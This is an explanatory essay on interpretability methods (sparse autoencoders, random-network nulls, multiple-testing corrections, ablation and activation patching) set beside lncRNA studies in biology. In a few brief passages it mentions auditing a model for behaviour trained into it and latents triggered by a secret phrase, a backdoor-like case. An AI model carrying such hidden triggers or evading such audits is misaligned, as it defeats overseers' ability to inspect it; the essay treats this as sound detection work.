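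The latents from random networks were mostly simple. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. In a re-randomised version, another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The SAEs had plenty of room for such latents, because each SAE had 262,144 latents (64 for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions), or about five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary.

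Heap and colleagues measured this simplicity with token entropy. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across the passages where it is most active. Its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise this way.

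Only the trained models had latents that combined high entropy with a high fuzzing score. This combination is reasonable evidence that a latent reflects something the model learned, though not that the model uses it. High entropy alone is not enough evidence of learning, because the control also had high entropy throughout, and its latents responded to many tokens with no explainable pattern.

Two other experiments had separated trained from random networks more easily. In one, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer language model, and Heap and colleagues report that interpretability scores there effectively distinguished random weights from trained ones. Many of the random network's latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Bricken and colleagues could not make sense of others, which were active on seemingly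 arbitrary pieces of computer code or typeset mathematics. The forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* quotes their description of these latents in response to Heap and colleagues. One commenter there argues that single-token latents explain why Heap and colleagues found similar scores for trained and random networks, because "active on this token" is the easiest kind of explanation to check.

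In the other experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because its concepts are often rare and closely tied to particular words. A fork in chess, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not be rare. It also depends on where several pieces stand, so it can't be identified from any single move in the record of the game. A network probably has to compute it, which a random network is unlikely to do by accident.

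### Structure that survives random weights

Heap and colleagues also raise an objection to treating their result as a simple false positive. Text has real structure, and a random network preserves much of it. In matrix form, a sparse sum of features is $x = Dz$, with the features' directions as the columns of $D$ and their strengths in $z$. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

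The directions have changed, but the sparse $z$ is the same. A complete network also applies nonlinear steps between the multiplications, but in small simulations the structure survived these too, and random networks sometimes seemed to make their inputs sparser.

So an SAE can describe a random network correctly. A direction in the network's activations does correspond to "trainers", and the explanation of the latent is accurate. But the high score does not show that training produced the feature. The plant DNA in human cells raised a similar difficulty, because it had its own introns and was therefore a poor baseline for splicing.

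Researchers could exclude this inherited structure by comparing each latent with the tokens in the input. They should keep it if they want to know everything a later layer could read, because a trained model may well use information about a single word. The random network is a baseline for what training added, which is narrower than what the network uses.

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

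Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They first checked whether SAEs could find known features by training four types of SAE on artificial activations. These activations had 100 dimensions and were generated from 3,200 feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, some features were much more common than others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

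When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none, though those three still explained about 67% of the variance. A dictionary can therefore be almost entirely wrong and still reconstruct the data well. The artificial features were independent, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not apply to language models. TopK also lost its advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions remained competitive, like those of the other types.

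For the real activations, Korznikov and colleagues built three kinds of partly random SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which contains the latents' directions. The table gives results for one type of SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the frozen decoder, it gives results from the better of two ways of choosing the random directions.

| SAE | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
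|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Directions stay close to their random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | Directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | What each latent responds to, apart from its threshold | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one latent most closely associated with a concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test measures whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others. An edit might replace some latents for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo", with the aim of making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at making the intended change and at avoiding others.

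The paper's summary reports that its baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But no single baseline achieved all of these scores. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but only 0.66 on probing.

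The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point $r$, which still allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$, and training is free to choose it. A latent can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a real feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the typical similarity between a random direction and a given feature is $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of matching an arbitrary feature closely. That is correct, but a partial match may be enough for editing. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.68, and with fully frozen directions it was about 0.55. This pattern suggests that the learned part of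 each direction was doing much of the work.

Some of the other editing scores are hard to interpret because an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, the average of complete failure at making the intended change and complete success at avoiding others. In a later layer of Gemma, the fully trained SAE scored 0.51 and the fully frozen versions scored 0.49. The scores are close because neither kind of SAE edited the model well, so they are not evidence that random directions work as well as learned ones.

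Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences statistically, with three training runs for each SAE. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) helps in judging whether the gaps are real. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to find how far apart two scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be scoring noise. The thresholds were 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By that standard, the 0.03 gap in interpretability is probably real, but the 0.03 gap in probing might not be. These thresholds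 are too low for comparing SAEs from separate training runs, because each run adds its own variation.

Chanin also found that most of these benchmarks could not reliably rank similar SAEs. On several, training with three different seeds produced three different winners. A small gap between a trained SAE and a partly random one may therefore reflect an insensitive benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues similarly present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. Their scores also shouldn't be compared with those of Heap and colleagues, who used a different scoring procedure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, reports that such choices strongly affect interpretability scores.

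### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. It has three parts:

- A statistic $T$ measures how well an explanation fits the network. For a probe, $T$ could be its accuracy.
- A family of null networks keeps the architecture but disrupts the computation under study. Researchers might randomise all the weights, randomise a few layers, rotate the activations at random or use a checkpoint from early in training.
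- A p-value gives the probability of a result at least this good if the real network were just another member of the family.

The researcher applies the same method to $B$ null networks and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score for the real network and $T_b$ is the score for null network $b$.

Suppose a probe has an accuracy of 84% on the real network and does at least as well on 3 of 99 random networks. Then $p = (1+3)/100 = 0.04$, where the 1 counts the real network itself. If the real network were no different from the others, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it would have a 4% chance of being in the top four. The lowest possible $p$ with 99 random networks is 0.01, when none of them matches the real one.

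The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null networks for each. In the first, probes on the language model BERT classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than chance at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer of a randomised BERT. Probes can do well on a randomised BERT because words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment, and a random network preserves information about which words are present.

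In the second task, probes identified parts of speech, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives the random layers. In the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a version of Pythia. The random networks in this task kept the trained embeddings. Probes explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. Probes on the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above those on the random ones, though the paper describes the improvement as slight. A slight improvement can be many standard deviations if random networks differ little from one another, so researchers should report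 the size of the difference as well as the p-value.

A significant result shows that the trained network differs from the random networks on the statistic being tested. For a probe, this means that training made the information easier to recover, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information.

### Testing thousands of latents

The original dead salmon study got its absurd result by testing many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Testing many SAE latents carries the same risk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) searches an SAE with 16,384 latents for signs of unusual behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Testing that many latents at the usual threshold of 0.05 would make about 819 appear significant even if none had a real effect.

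The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 16,384 latents, each one needs

$$p \le \frac{0.05}{16{,}384} \approx 0.000003$$

The lowest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so the researcher needs $B + 1 \ge 327{,}680$, or about 328,000 random networks, each with its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train each of their SAEs on one processor. At that rate, training the whole set would take about 450 years.

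Latents also lack natural counterparts. A researcher can compare a probe on layer 6 of the trained network with one on layer 6 of a random network, but latent 512 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 512 in another. A pooled null deals with both problems by combining all the latents from all the random networks into one reference set. For $m$ latents per SAE,

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{pooled null latents that score at least } T_j\}}{mB + 1}$$

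With 16,384 latents, 20 random networks supply 327,680 null scores, which is just enough to meet the Bonferroni threshold.

The saving depends on two assumptions. The first is that the null scores are close to independent. If one of the 20 networks happened to give high scores throughout, its 16,384 high scores would all result from a single accident. The second is that every latent has the same null distribution, which is clearly false for fuzzing scores because single-token latents are much easier to explain than others. A trained latent that responds to a broad topic should be compared with random-network latents of similar token entropy. If it is compared with single-token latents such as "trainers" and "Stark" instead, a learned feature could fail the test.

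One could also compare every trained latent with the highest score in each random network. This automatically corrects for the number of latents and needs only 19 random networks to reach a threshold of 0.05. But hardly any trained latent could pass, because at least one of the 16,384 latents in a random network will probably have an almost perfect fuzzing score.

Researchers who want a list of candidates for further experiments can usually accept some errors in it. They can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of the list that is wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from lowest to highest and finding the largest $k$ for which

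$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

where $q$ is the acceptable rate. The first $k$ latents then go on the list. If $q$ is 5% and 1,000 latents qualify, the threshold is about 0.003, roughly 1,000 times as lenient as Bonferroni's. About 50 of the 1,000 may be false discoveries. An auditor could accept that if the next step were to test every candidate, but not if the list were the final report.

### Three kinds of null

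These experiments randomise different things, so they provide baselines for different claims. The table's comparison with biology is an inference from the experiments and does not appear in the papers.

| What is random | What stays intact | What an excess over the null supports | Nearest biological equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | The architecture and the text | Training changed what the method finds | Scrambling a cell's whole genome |
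| The dictionary | The trained network | The SAE learned better directions than chance would give | Replacing a gene catalogue with random stretches of DNA |
| A direction in the activations | The trained network | The network responds to this direction in particular | Putting random DNA into a living cell |

Randomising all of a network's weights is like scrambling a cell's entire genome, which is much more drastic than adding random DNA to the cell. The yeast and mouse cells that received random or reversed DNA kept their own genomes, and so kept the RNA polymerase and other proteins that could act on the new sequence. A cell whose entire genome had been scrambled would have none of these proteins and would die. A fully randomised network likewise loses the trained later layers that might have responded to an activation.

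Testing random directions in an intact network is closer to the cell experiments. The later layers still work, and there is no reason to expect that training gave the chosen direction a function. Any change in the model's behaviour therefore shows how strongly a working network reacts to an arbitrary disturbance. Of the three nulls, only this one supplies a direct baseline for use, because the model still has useful behaviour to measure.

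*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) includes such a control. The study trained 15 SAE dictionaries on a model that analyses images of the sky, added a direction from each to the model's activations, and measured how much of an intended change in the output this recovered. A random direction of the same size recovered 13.4%. All 15 dictionaries did better, so their directions had some specific effect. But only two beat the much simpler method of subtracting one average activation from another. Changing only the random seed for SAE training could shift the result by 18.4 percentage points.

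The size of the disturbance mattered a great deal. When the researchers made the added directions larger, the random control recovered as much as 48%. One possible reason is that a random direction overlaps slightly with every direction the network uses. In 2,304 dimensions, a random vector of length 100 typically has a component of about 2 along any given direction, which could be enough to affect a sensitive computation. A comparison with random directions therefore means little unless both disturbances are the same size, and that size should be within the range the network normally encounters.

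Random directions can also serve as a baseline for activity. The experimenter measures how strongly the network's ordinary activations point along a random direction, rather than adding the direction to them, and checks whether the pattern has a simple explanation. This is the closest match to sequencing the RNA that a cell makes from random DNA. Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder is a similar test, since each latent responds to a random direction in the activations of a working model. About 30% of these latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing would give 0.5, so apparently meaningful activity is fairly common even along directions that nobody selected. Scores for a fully trained SAE were much higher, averaging 0.90.

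The match with random DNA is still imperfect. A biologist can insert new DNA and compare the cell with and without it, but every direction in a network's activations already exists, and the network's normal activity has some component along almost all of them. A random direction might even lie close to one the network uses, although this is very unlikely in thousands of dimensions.

Random directions, like shuffled genomes, can also be generated in more than one way. If every direction is equally likely, most will lie largely where the network's activations hardly vary, and the network may be insensitive to them. Korznikov and colleagues also drew directions from a distribution with the same variances and correlations as real activations. For the frozen decoder in the table above, this raised the variance explained from 0.43 to 0.57. Directions drawn this way are a stricter control because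 they resemble the network's normal activity without being chosen for any particular meaning.

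## What removing a part shows

Activity can suggest which RNAs or latents are worth testing, but to find out whether a part is used, researchers have to test what happens without it. Biologists remove an RNA and observe the cell or animal, and interpretability researchers overwrite an activation and observe the model's output. Both experiments can mislead, because a part may contribute even if removing it changes nothing, and an intervention may cause damage that has little to do with the part's normal role.

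### Three ways to remove an RNA

*Emerging Functions of lncRNA Loci beyond the Transcript Itself* (Núñez-Martínez and Recillas-Targa, 2022), like Doolittle, distinguishes the effects of a lncRNA from those of the act of transcription and of regulatory DNA in the same region. The main experimental methods differ in which of the three they remove.

| Method | How it works | RNA | Transcription | DNA |
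|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The enzyme Cas9 cuts the DNA on both sides of a region, which then drops out | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| CRISPR interference | A version of Cas9 that cannot cut sits where transcription starts and represses the DNA around it | Removed | Removed | Intact, but repressed nearby |
| RNA targeting | The enzyme Cas13, or a short matching strand, leads to the RNA's destruction after the cell has made it | Removed | Intact | Intact |

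In CRISPR methods, a short guide RNA leads an enzyme to a matching DNA sequence. Deleting a base or two often disables a protein-coding gene because it garbles the rest of the protein. A deletion that small usually does nothing to a lncRNA, so biologists have to delete more, and the deleted piece may include DNA that controls other genes.

*Individual long non-coding RNAs have no overt functions in zebrafish embryogenesis* (Goudarzi, Berg and colleagues, 2019) describes two separate deletions affecting a zebrafish lncRNA called lnc-phox2bb. Removing 652 bases around the transcription start site cut the amount of RNA by 99%, and the fish developed normally. Removing 9,361 bases cut the RNA by only 87%, but the embryos had defective jaws and swim bladders that did not inflate. The longer deletion included DNA with the chemical marks of enhancers, sequences that boost the transcription of nearby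 genes. A biologist who had made only the longer deletion could easily have concluded that the fish needed the RNA.

Even the whole RNA can be too large a unit to test. Some lncRNAs carry much smaller RNAs, called snoRNAs, in their introns, which guide chemical changes to the cell's ribosomes. *SNHG family lncRNAs promote Ewing sarcoma cell fitness* describes a CRISPR interference screen of 1,162 regions in a childhood cancer, and attributes the benefit that one family of lncRNAs gives the cancer cells to the snoRNAs in their introns. CRISPR interference stops the cell from making both the lncRNA and its snoRNAs, so it cannot separate their effects.

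Targeting an RNA gives the most direct evidence about it, provided the tool destroys only that RNA. *A CRISPR/Cas13-based approach demonstrates biological relevance of vlinc class* states that older RNA-targeting methods often substantially affect other RNAs. Cas13 may also cut RNAs that resemble its target, and it can damage unrelated ones, more so when the target is abundant.

### Xist, an RNA that embryos need

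Xist is the clearest case of a lncRNA with a function. Female mammals have two X chromosomes and males have one, so female embryos shut one down to avoid a double dose of its products. Xist RNA coats that chromosome and silences it. Female embryos that inherit an Xist deletion from their father usually die. Male mice without Xist can still make sperm, as expected if the RNA's function is to silence a second X.

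*Female mice lacking Xist RNA show partial dosage compensation* reports that some females survive to term without the RNA, although they are smaller and fewer than expected. A researcher who examined only a few survivors might underestimate how important Xist is.

Other experiments added the RNA instead of removing it. Weitzman's *Analysing Xist* describes work by Anton Wutz and colleagues on mouse stem cells with an extra Xist gene that the researchers could switch on. Removing the front end of the gene abolished silencing, while large deletions in the middle and towards the other end did not. The versions that failed to silence still had a working promoter, so transcription alone was evidently not enough.

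The effect of removing a part also depends on timing. Developing cells need Xist for a limited period to silence an X chromosome, which can then stay silent without it. A researcher who removed the RNA only after that period could wrongly conclude that it never did anything. A similar error is possible in a network. If a layer-5 unit has already copied some information from an early token, removing that information from the token at layer 10 may have no effect.

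### Screens of thousands of lncRNAs

Xist attracted attention because of what it does, so it says little about a typical entry in a catalogue. For that, biologists need to test many lncRNAs at once. The largest early attempt was by Liu, Horlbeck and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPRi-based genome-scale identification of functional long noncoding RNA loci in human cells*. They designed ten guides for the start site of each of 16,401 lncRNA genes and added them in bulk to seven human cell lines, six of them cancer-like and one made of stem cells. After 12 to 20 days of growth, they counted the guides by sequencing. A guide that slowed growth became rarer, and they measured this by

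$$\gamma = \frac{\log_2(\text{change in the guide's share})}{\text{number of cell doublings}}$$

A guide with $\gamma = -0.1$ falls to half its original share after ten doublings.

They scored each gene's effect by averaging its three strongest guides out of ten. Choosing the strongest three would make almost any gene appear to have an effect, so they also assembled fake genes from guides that match nothing in the genome. They then set the threshold so that about 5% of hits should be false. ENCODE's argument lacked this kind of null model.

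The screen produced 668 hits. Liu and colleagues set aside 169 because the lncRNA started within 1,000 bases of the start of an essential protein-coding gene, which CRISPR interference could also have silenced. That left 499, of which 89% affected growth in only one cell line and none did so in all seven, although cells in all seven lines make more than 1,300 of the lncRNAs, according to *Interrogating the noncoding genome in a high-throughput fashion*.

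Could the screens simply have missed the same lncRNAs in other lines? Suppose that every hit mattered in all seven lines and that each screen detected it with probability $q$. The share of hits appearing in exactly one line would be

$$\frac{7q(1-q)^6}{1-(1-q)^7}$$

which equals 89% only if $q$ is about 4%. That is implausibly low, since essential protein-coding genes tend to show up across many cell types. Liu and colleagues also found that silencing a lncRNA changed the activity of many genes in the line where it affected growth, but hardly any elsewhere. Some of the specificity does come from the design, because they used the full library in only one line and about a third of it in each of the others.

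For the same reason, the 3% hit rate (499 of 16,401) is a poor estimate of the share of lncRNAs that have a function. Most were tested in a single leukaemia line, and growth is only one of the things a cell does. In stem cells alone, 326 of 5,534 genes were hits, or 6%.

### Higher counts from Cas13, and a dispute

A screen that destroyed the RNA directly found far more. Liang and colleagues used a library of 75,000 guides (Palmgren, *CRISPR Screens Identify Vital lncRNAs*, 2024) to target about 6,200 lncRNAs with Cas13 in five cell lines (*Transcriptome-scale RNA-targeting CRISPR screens reveal essential lncRNAs in human cells*, 2024). They classified 778 lncRNAs as essential, 46 of them in every line. Liang told the New York Genome Center that the transcripts "are not junk" (*Finding Function for Noncoding RNAs Using a New Kind of CRISPR*).

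*Off-target effects as confounders of Cas13d-based lncRNA screens* reanalysed the data, found that 68.1% of the guides that slowed growth also matched essential protein-coding genes, and concluded that many of the hits are false, especially among the lncRNAs that seemed essential in many lines. This makes sense because damage to a protein that every cell needs would slow every line. The original study had confirmed some hits with further experiments, but these also showed reduced activity in the same protein-coding genes.

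The 68.1% is not the share of false hits, because a guide can match a second gene without silencing it. The figure would also be more informative alongside the corresponding share for guides that had no effect on growth. Still, the objection is serious enough to cast doubt on the 12.5% hit rate.

The data record for a newer version of the study, *Essential lncRNAs in the human transcriptome [CRISPR]* (2026), reports 788 essential lncRNAs out of about 5,500. This 14% hit rate is slightly higher than before. The record also mentions confirmation with individual perturbations, which helps only if the guides used to confirm the hits do not share the original guides' off-target matches. *Genome-scale pan-cancer interrogation of lncRNA dependencies using CasRx*, a separate project with a library covering 24,171 lncRNA genes, also found both widely essential and context-specific lncRNAs. It used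 the same type of enzyme, so its hits need the same check for off-target matches.

The methods may also detect different lncRNAs. *CRISPRi screen uncovers lncRNA regulators of human monocyte growth* notes that its hits were mostly lncRNAs that overlap or regulate neighbouring genes, whereas Cas13 can find those that act elsewhere in the cell. Both methods sometimes activated antiviral genes. The lncRNAs may regulate those genes, or dying cells may switch them on.

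| Study | Method | RNAs tested | RNAs with an effect | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | CRISPR interference, seven human lines | 16,401 | 499 | 3% |
| Liang and colleagues, 2024 | Cas13, five human lines | About 6,200 | 778 (disputed) | 12.5% |
| Deletion screen described in *Interrogating the noncoding genome in a high-throughput fashion* | Cas9 deletion, human tumour cells | 671 | 51 | 7.6% |
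| Goudarzi and colleagues | Cas9 deletion, whole zebrafish | 25 | 0 | 0% |

The zebrafish result gives the most reason for scepticism. Goudarzi and colleagues chose 24 lncRNAs that seemed likely to matter, for reasons such as conservation or a position near a developmental gene, plus one messenger RNA thought to have a second, non-coding role. Their 32 deletions reduced levels of these RNAs by 94% on average. Some embryos without the messenger RNA had a single eye, as expected from the loss of its protein. Otherwise, the team reported notable abnormalities with only one of the 32 deletions, the long one in lnc-phox2bb.

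None of the 24 lncRNAs proved essential, but the sample is small. If 12% of similar lncRNAs were essential, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none. The researchers had chosen promising candidates, though, so the rate among ordinary lncRNAs is probably lower. They also checked only for obvious defects in development, survival and fertility. Activity changed more than twofold in ten of the 40 neighbouring genes they measured, so many of the deletions had some effect.

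### Overwriting an activation

Interpretability researchers call the removal of part of a network ablation. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer, $d$ a direction of length 1, and $a = h \cdot d$ the amount of that direction present. To change $a$ to a new value $a'$ and leave everything else alone, the experimenter computes

$$h' = h + (a' - a)\,d$$

and lets the rest of the network run on $h'$. The common methods differ only in how they choose $a'$:

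- Zero ablation sets it to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of inputs.
- Resampling takes the value from another input chosen at random.
- Activation patching takes the value from an input chosen to differ in one respect.

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations. The next step is to run the model on the second prompt, but with one activation replaced by the saved value. If $m$ is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Tokyo", the effect of the patch is

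$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Japan}}}{m_{\text{France}} - m_{\text{Japan}}}$$

Suppose $m$ is 6 on the French prompt, −6 on the Japanese prompt and 3 after the patch. Then $R = 9/12 = 0.75$, so replacing this one activation moved $m$ three quarters of the way from its value on the Japanese prompt to its value on the French one.

Each of these interventions resembles something biologists do, although the pairings below are an inference and some are looser than others.

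| Biological experiment | Closest network experiment | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting DNA | Setting weights to zero | Stored information is lost for every cell or input |
| CRISPR interference | Switching off a whole component | Everything that the component produces disappears |
| Destroying the RNA | Zero ablation of one direction | The source still works but one of its products is missing |
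| Substituting a different sequence of the same length | Resampling | The amount is realistic but the content is wrong |
| Adding Xist from an extra gene | Activation patching | The test is whether the product is enough to cause the effect |

Mean ablation has no good counterpart, since there is no such thing as an average RNA sequence.

Networks are much easier to experiment on. A researcher can run the same input with and without a part, undo the change exactly, and repeat this thousands of times. Formally, the intervention changes only its target, but a different kind of off-target effect occurs when directions overlap, as in the earlier film example.

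### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose that two parts of a network, $a$ and $b$, both detect that a customer has asked about fraud. Each has the value 1 when that happens. A later unit issues a warning of strength

$$y = \min(1,\; a + b)$$

Either part is enough to produce the full warning.

| Part removed | $a + b$ | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 1 |
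| Both | 0 | 0 |

Testing the parts one at a time would suggest that neither matters, but removing both eliminates the warning. An experimenter who doesn't already suspect these two parts may have to search about 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 latents, and would have to test triples if a third part also served as a backup.

Patching in the opposite direction can help. If a researcher copies $a = 1$ from a conversation about fraud into an input unrelated to fraud, where $a$ and $b$ are both 0, the warning rises from 0 to 1, so $a$ can cause it. Copying $a = 0$ into the conversation about fraud changes nothing. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a redundant part.

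*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where the data are too weak to choose between explanations. Allowing only simple explanations, the usual remedy for underspecification, would be a mistake here, because the simplest explanation of the warning includes only $a$ and would wrongly predict that removing $a$ stops the warning.

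### Parts that change when another is missing

In the example, $b$ does the same thing whether or not $a$ is present, but sometimes a backup becomes stronger when the main part is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, components that move information between tokens, copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed the main ones, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

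When one part of a network is removed, another can make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) names this after the monster that grew new heads. It happens within a single run of the network, without any change to the weights. Suppose attention head A adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and head B adds 1, for a total of 4. If B adds 3.2 once A is removed, the total drops by only 0.8, although A was directly contributing 3.

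A simple way to find the missing 2.2 points is to remove A while holding B at its original value. The total then falls by 3, to 1, and this drop measures A's direct contribution. The 0.8 is also correct, but it measures how much worse the network does without A. An auditor who wants to disable a behaviour needs to know the 0.8, while the 3 is more informative for explaining how the network normally produces the behaviour.

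Some self-repair happens without a dedicated backup. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of it to normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. If the activations are $(3, 4)$, their length is 5, and dividing by it gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Removing the first number leaves $(0, 4)$, which becomes $(0, 1)$. The second number grows from 0.8 to 1 only because the length fell from 5 to 4. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was noisy and usually incomplete.

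Cells can compensate for lost genes too, for instance by making more of a related gene's product. This takes time and may depend on how the gene was disabled, so a permanent deletion can appear harmless when a sudden loss would cause harm. Biologists can't hold every other gene at its original level the way an interpretability researcher can hold B.

Goudarzi and colleagues tested for compensation in another way. Earlier experiments had used morpholinos, synthetic strands that bind to an RNA and interfere with it, against a conserved lncRNA called cyrano. The embryos developed small heads, swollen hearts and kinked tails, but fish with cyrano deleted were healthy. Either the deletion mutants were compensating, or the morpholinos were harming something else. The researchers injected the morpholinos into mutants that lacked the sites where they bind, and these embryos developed the same defects.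 The morpholinos must therefore have been acting elsewhere, and compensation was not needed to explain the mutants' health.

### Use that is too rare to see

An average can hide a part that matters a great deal on a few inputs. Suppose that a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and that removing it raises the model's loss there by 2 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm unit of prediction error, so a rise of 2 nats divides the probability of the correct token by $e^2$, or about 7.4. It might fall from 80% to 11%. The change in average loss is

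$$\frac{2}{100{,}000} = 0.00002 \text{ nats}$$

which would disappear in rounding in most reports. A test on 10,000 tokens would have a 90% chance of not including a single relevant one, and would then give exactly zero.

The biological equivalent is Palazzo and Lee's example of an RNA whose loss reduces the number of offspring by 0.1%. A laboratory would miss such an effect. If losing the RNA lowered the survival of fish from 90% to 89.9%, a researcher would need about 1.4 million fish in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Goudarzi and colleagues tested fertility with at least 15 pairs of adults per deletion, which is enough to detect sterility but not a slight decline in fertility.

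The fish experiment is limited by random variation between animals, so only a larger sample or a more sensitive measurement would help. A network, by contrast, gives the same output every time for the same input, so a difference of 0.00002 nats on fixed text is real if it exceeds rounding error. The difficulty is finding the relevant text, which an experimenter can do by searching a large collection for tokens where the latent is active. Averaging over those tokens alone gives a difference of 2 nats instead of 0.00002.

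This works only if the collection includes such a token, and ordinary text may not contain one if the latent detects a secret phrase. Biologists have the same problem with lncRNAs that act in only one type of cell. They can narrow the search to cells that contain the RNA, since nearly all the lncRNAs that Liu and colleagues found to affect growth in a cell line were present in that line. But an RNA's presence in a line did not predict whether it would affect growth there, so each line still had to be tested.

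### Damage from states that never occur

Interventions can also make an irrelevant part look important. Suppose that an activation $a$ always lies between 9 and 11, and a later unit computes

$$u = \max(0,\; 5 - a)$$

In normal operation, the unit $u$ is always 0. Setting $a$ to zero gives $u = 5$, and if $u$ has a large effect on the output, the model may start producing nonsense. The experimenter would conclude that the model relies on $a$, but the ablation has switched on a unit that $a$ never affects within its usual range.

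Mean ablation would set $a$ to about 10 and avoid the problem in this case. It fails if the normal values fall into two groups. An activation that is always 1 or −1 may average 0, a value that the rest of the network never receives. Resampling uses only values that occur normally, but it can combine them unnaturally, for example by putting a French language signal in the middle of an English sentence. No method is safe in every case, so a result is more convincing if several agree.

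Patching along a chosen direction carries a subtler risk, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). Consider a network with three activations and the output

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

On every normal input, $h_1$ and $h_3$ are both 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, while $h_2$ is always 0. The network therefore gets its answer from $h_3$. We can patch from a true statement into a false one along the direction $d = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which has no $h_3$ component.

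| Activations | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False statement | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| False statement after the patch | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The patch reverses the answer even though $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is dormant. Because $d$ combines the two, the difference in $h_1$ pushes $h_2$ to a value it never normally has. Patching either one alone would change nothing. The reversal misleadingly makes $d$ look like the place where the network stores whether a statement is true. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2, including on the task with Mary and John.

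Wu, Geiger and colleagues disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They showed that reasonable explanations can meet the technical definition of an illusion, because a direction that a network uses may also include a component that later layers ignore. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions.

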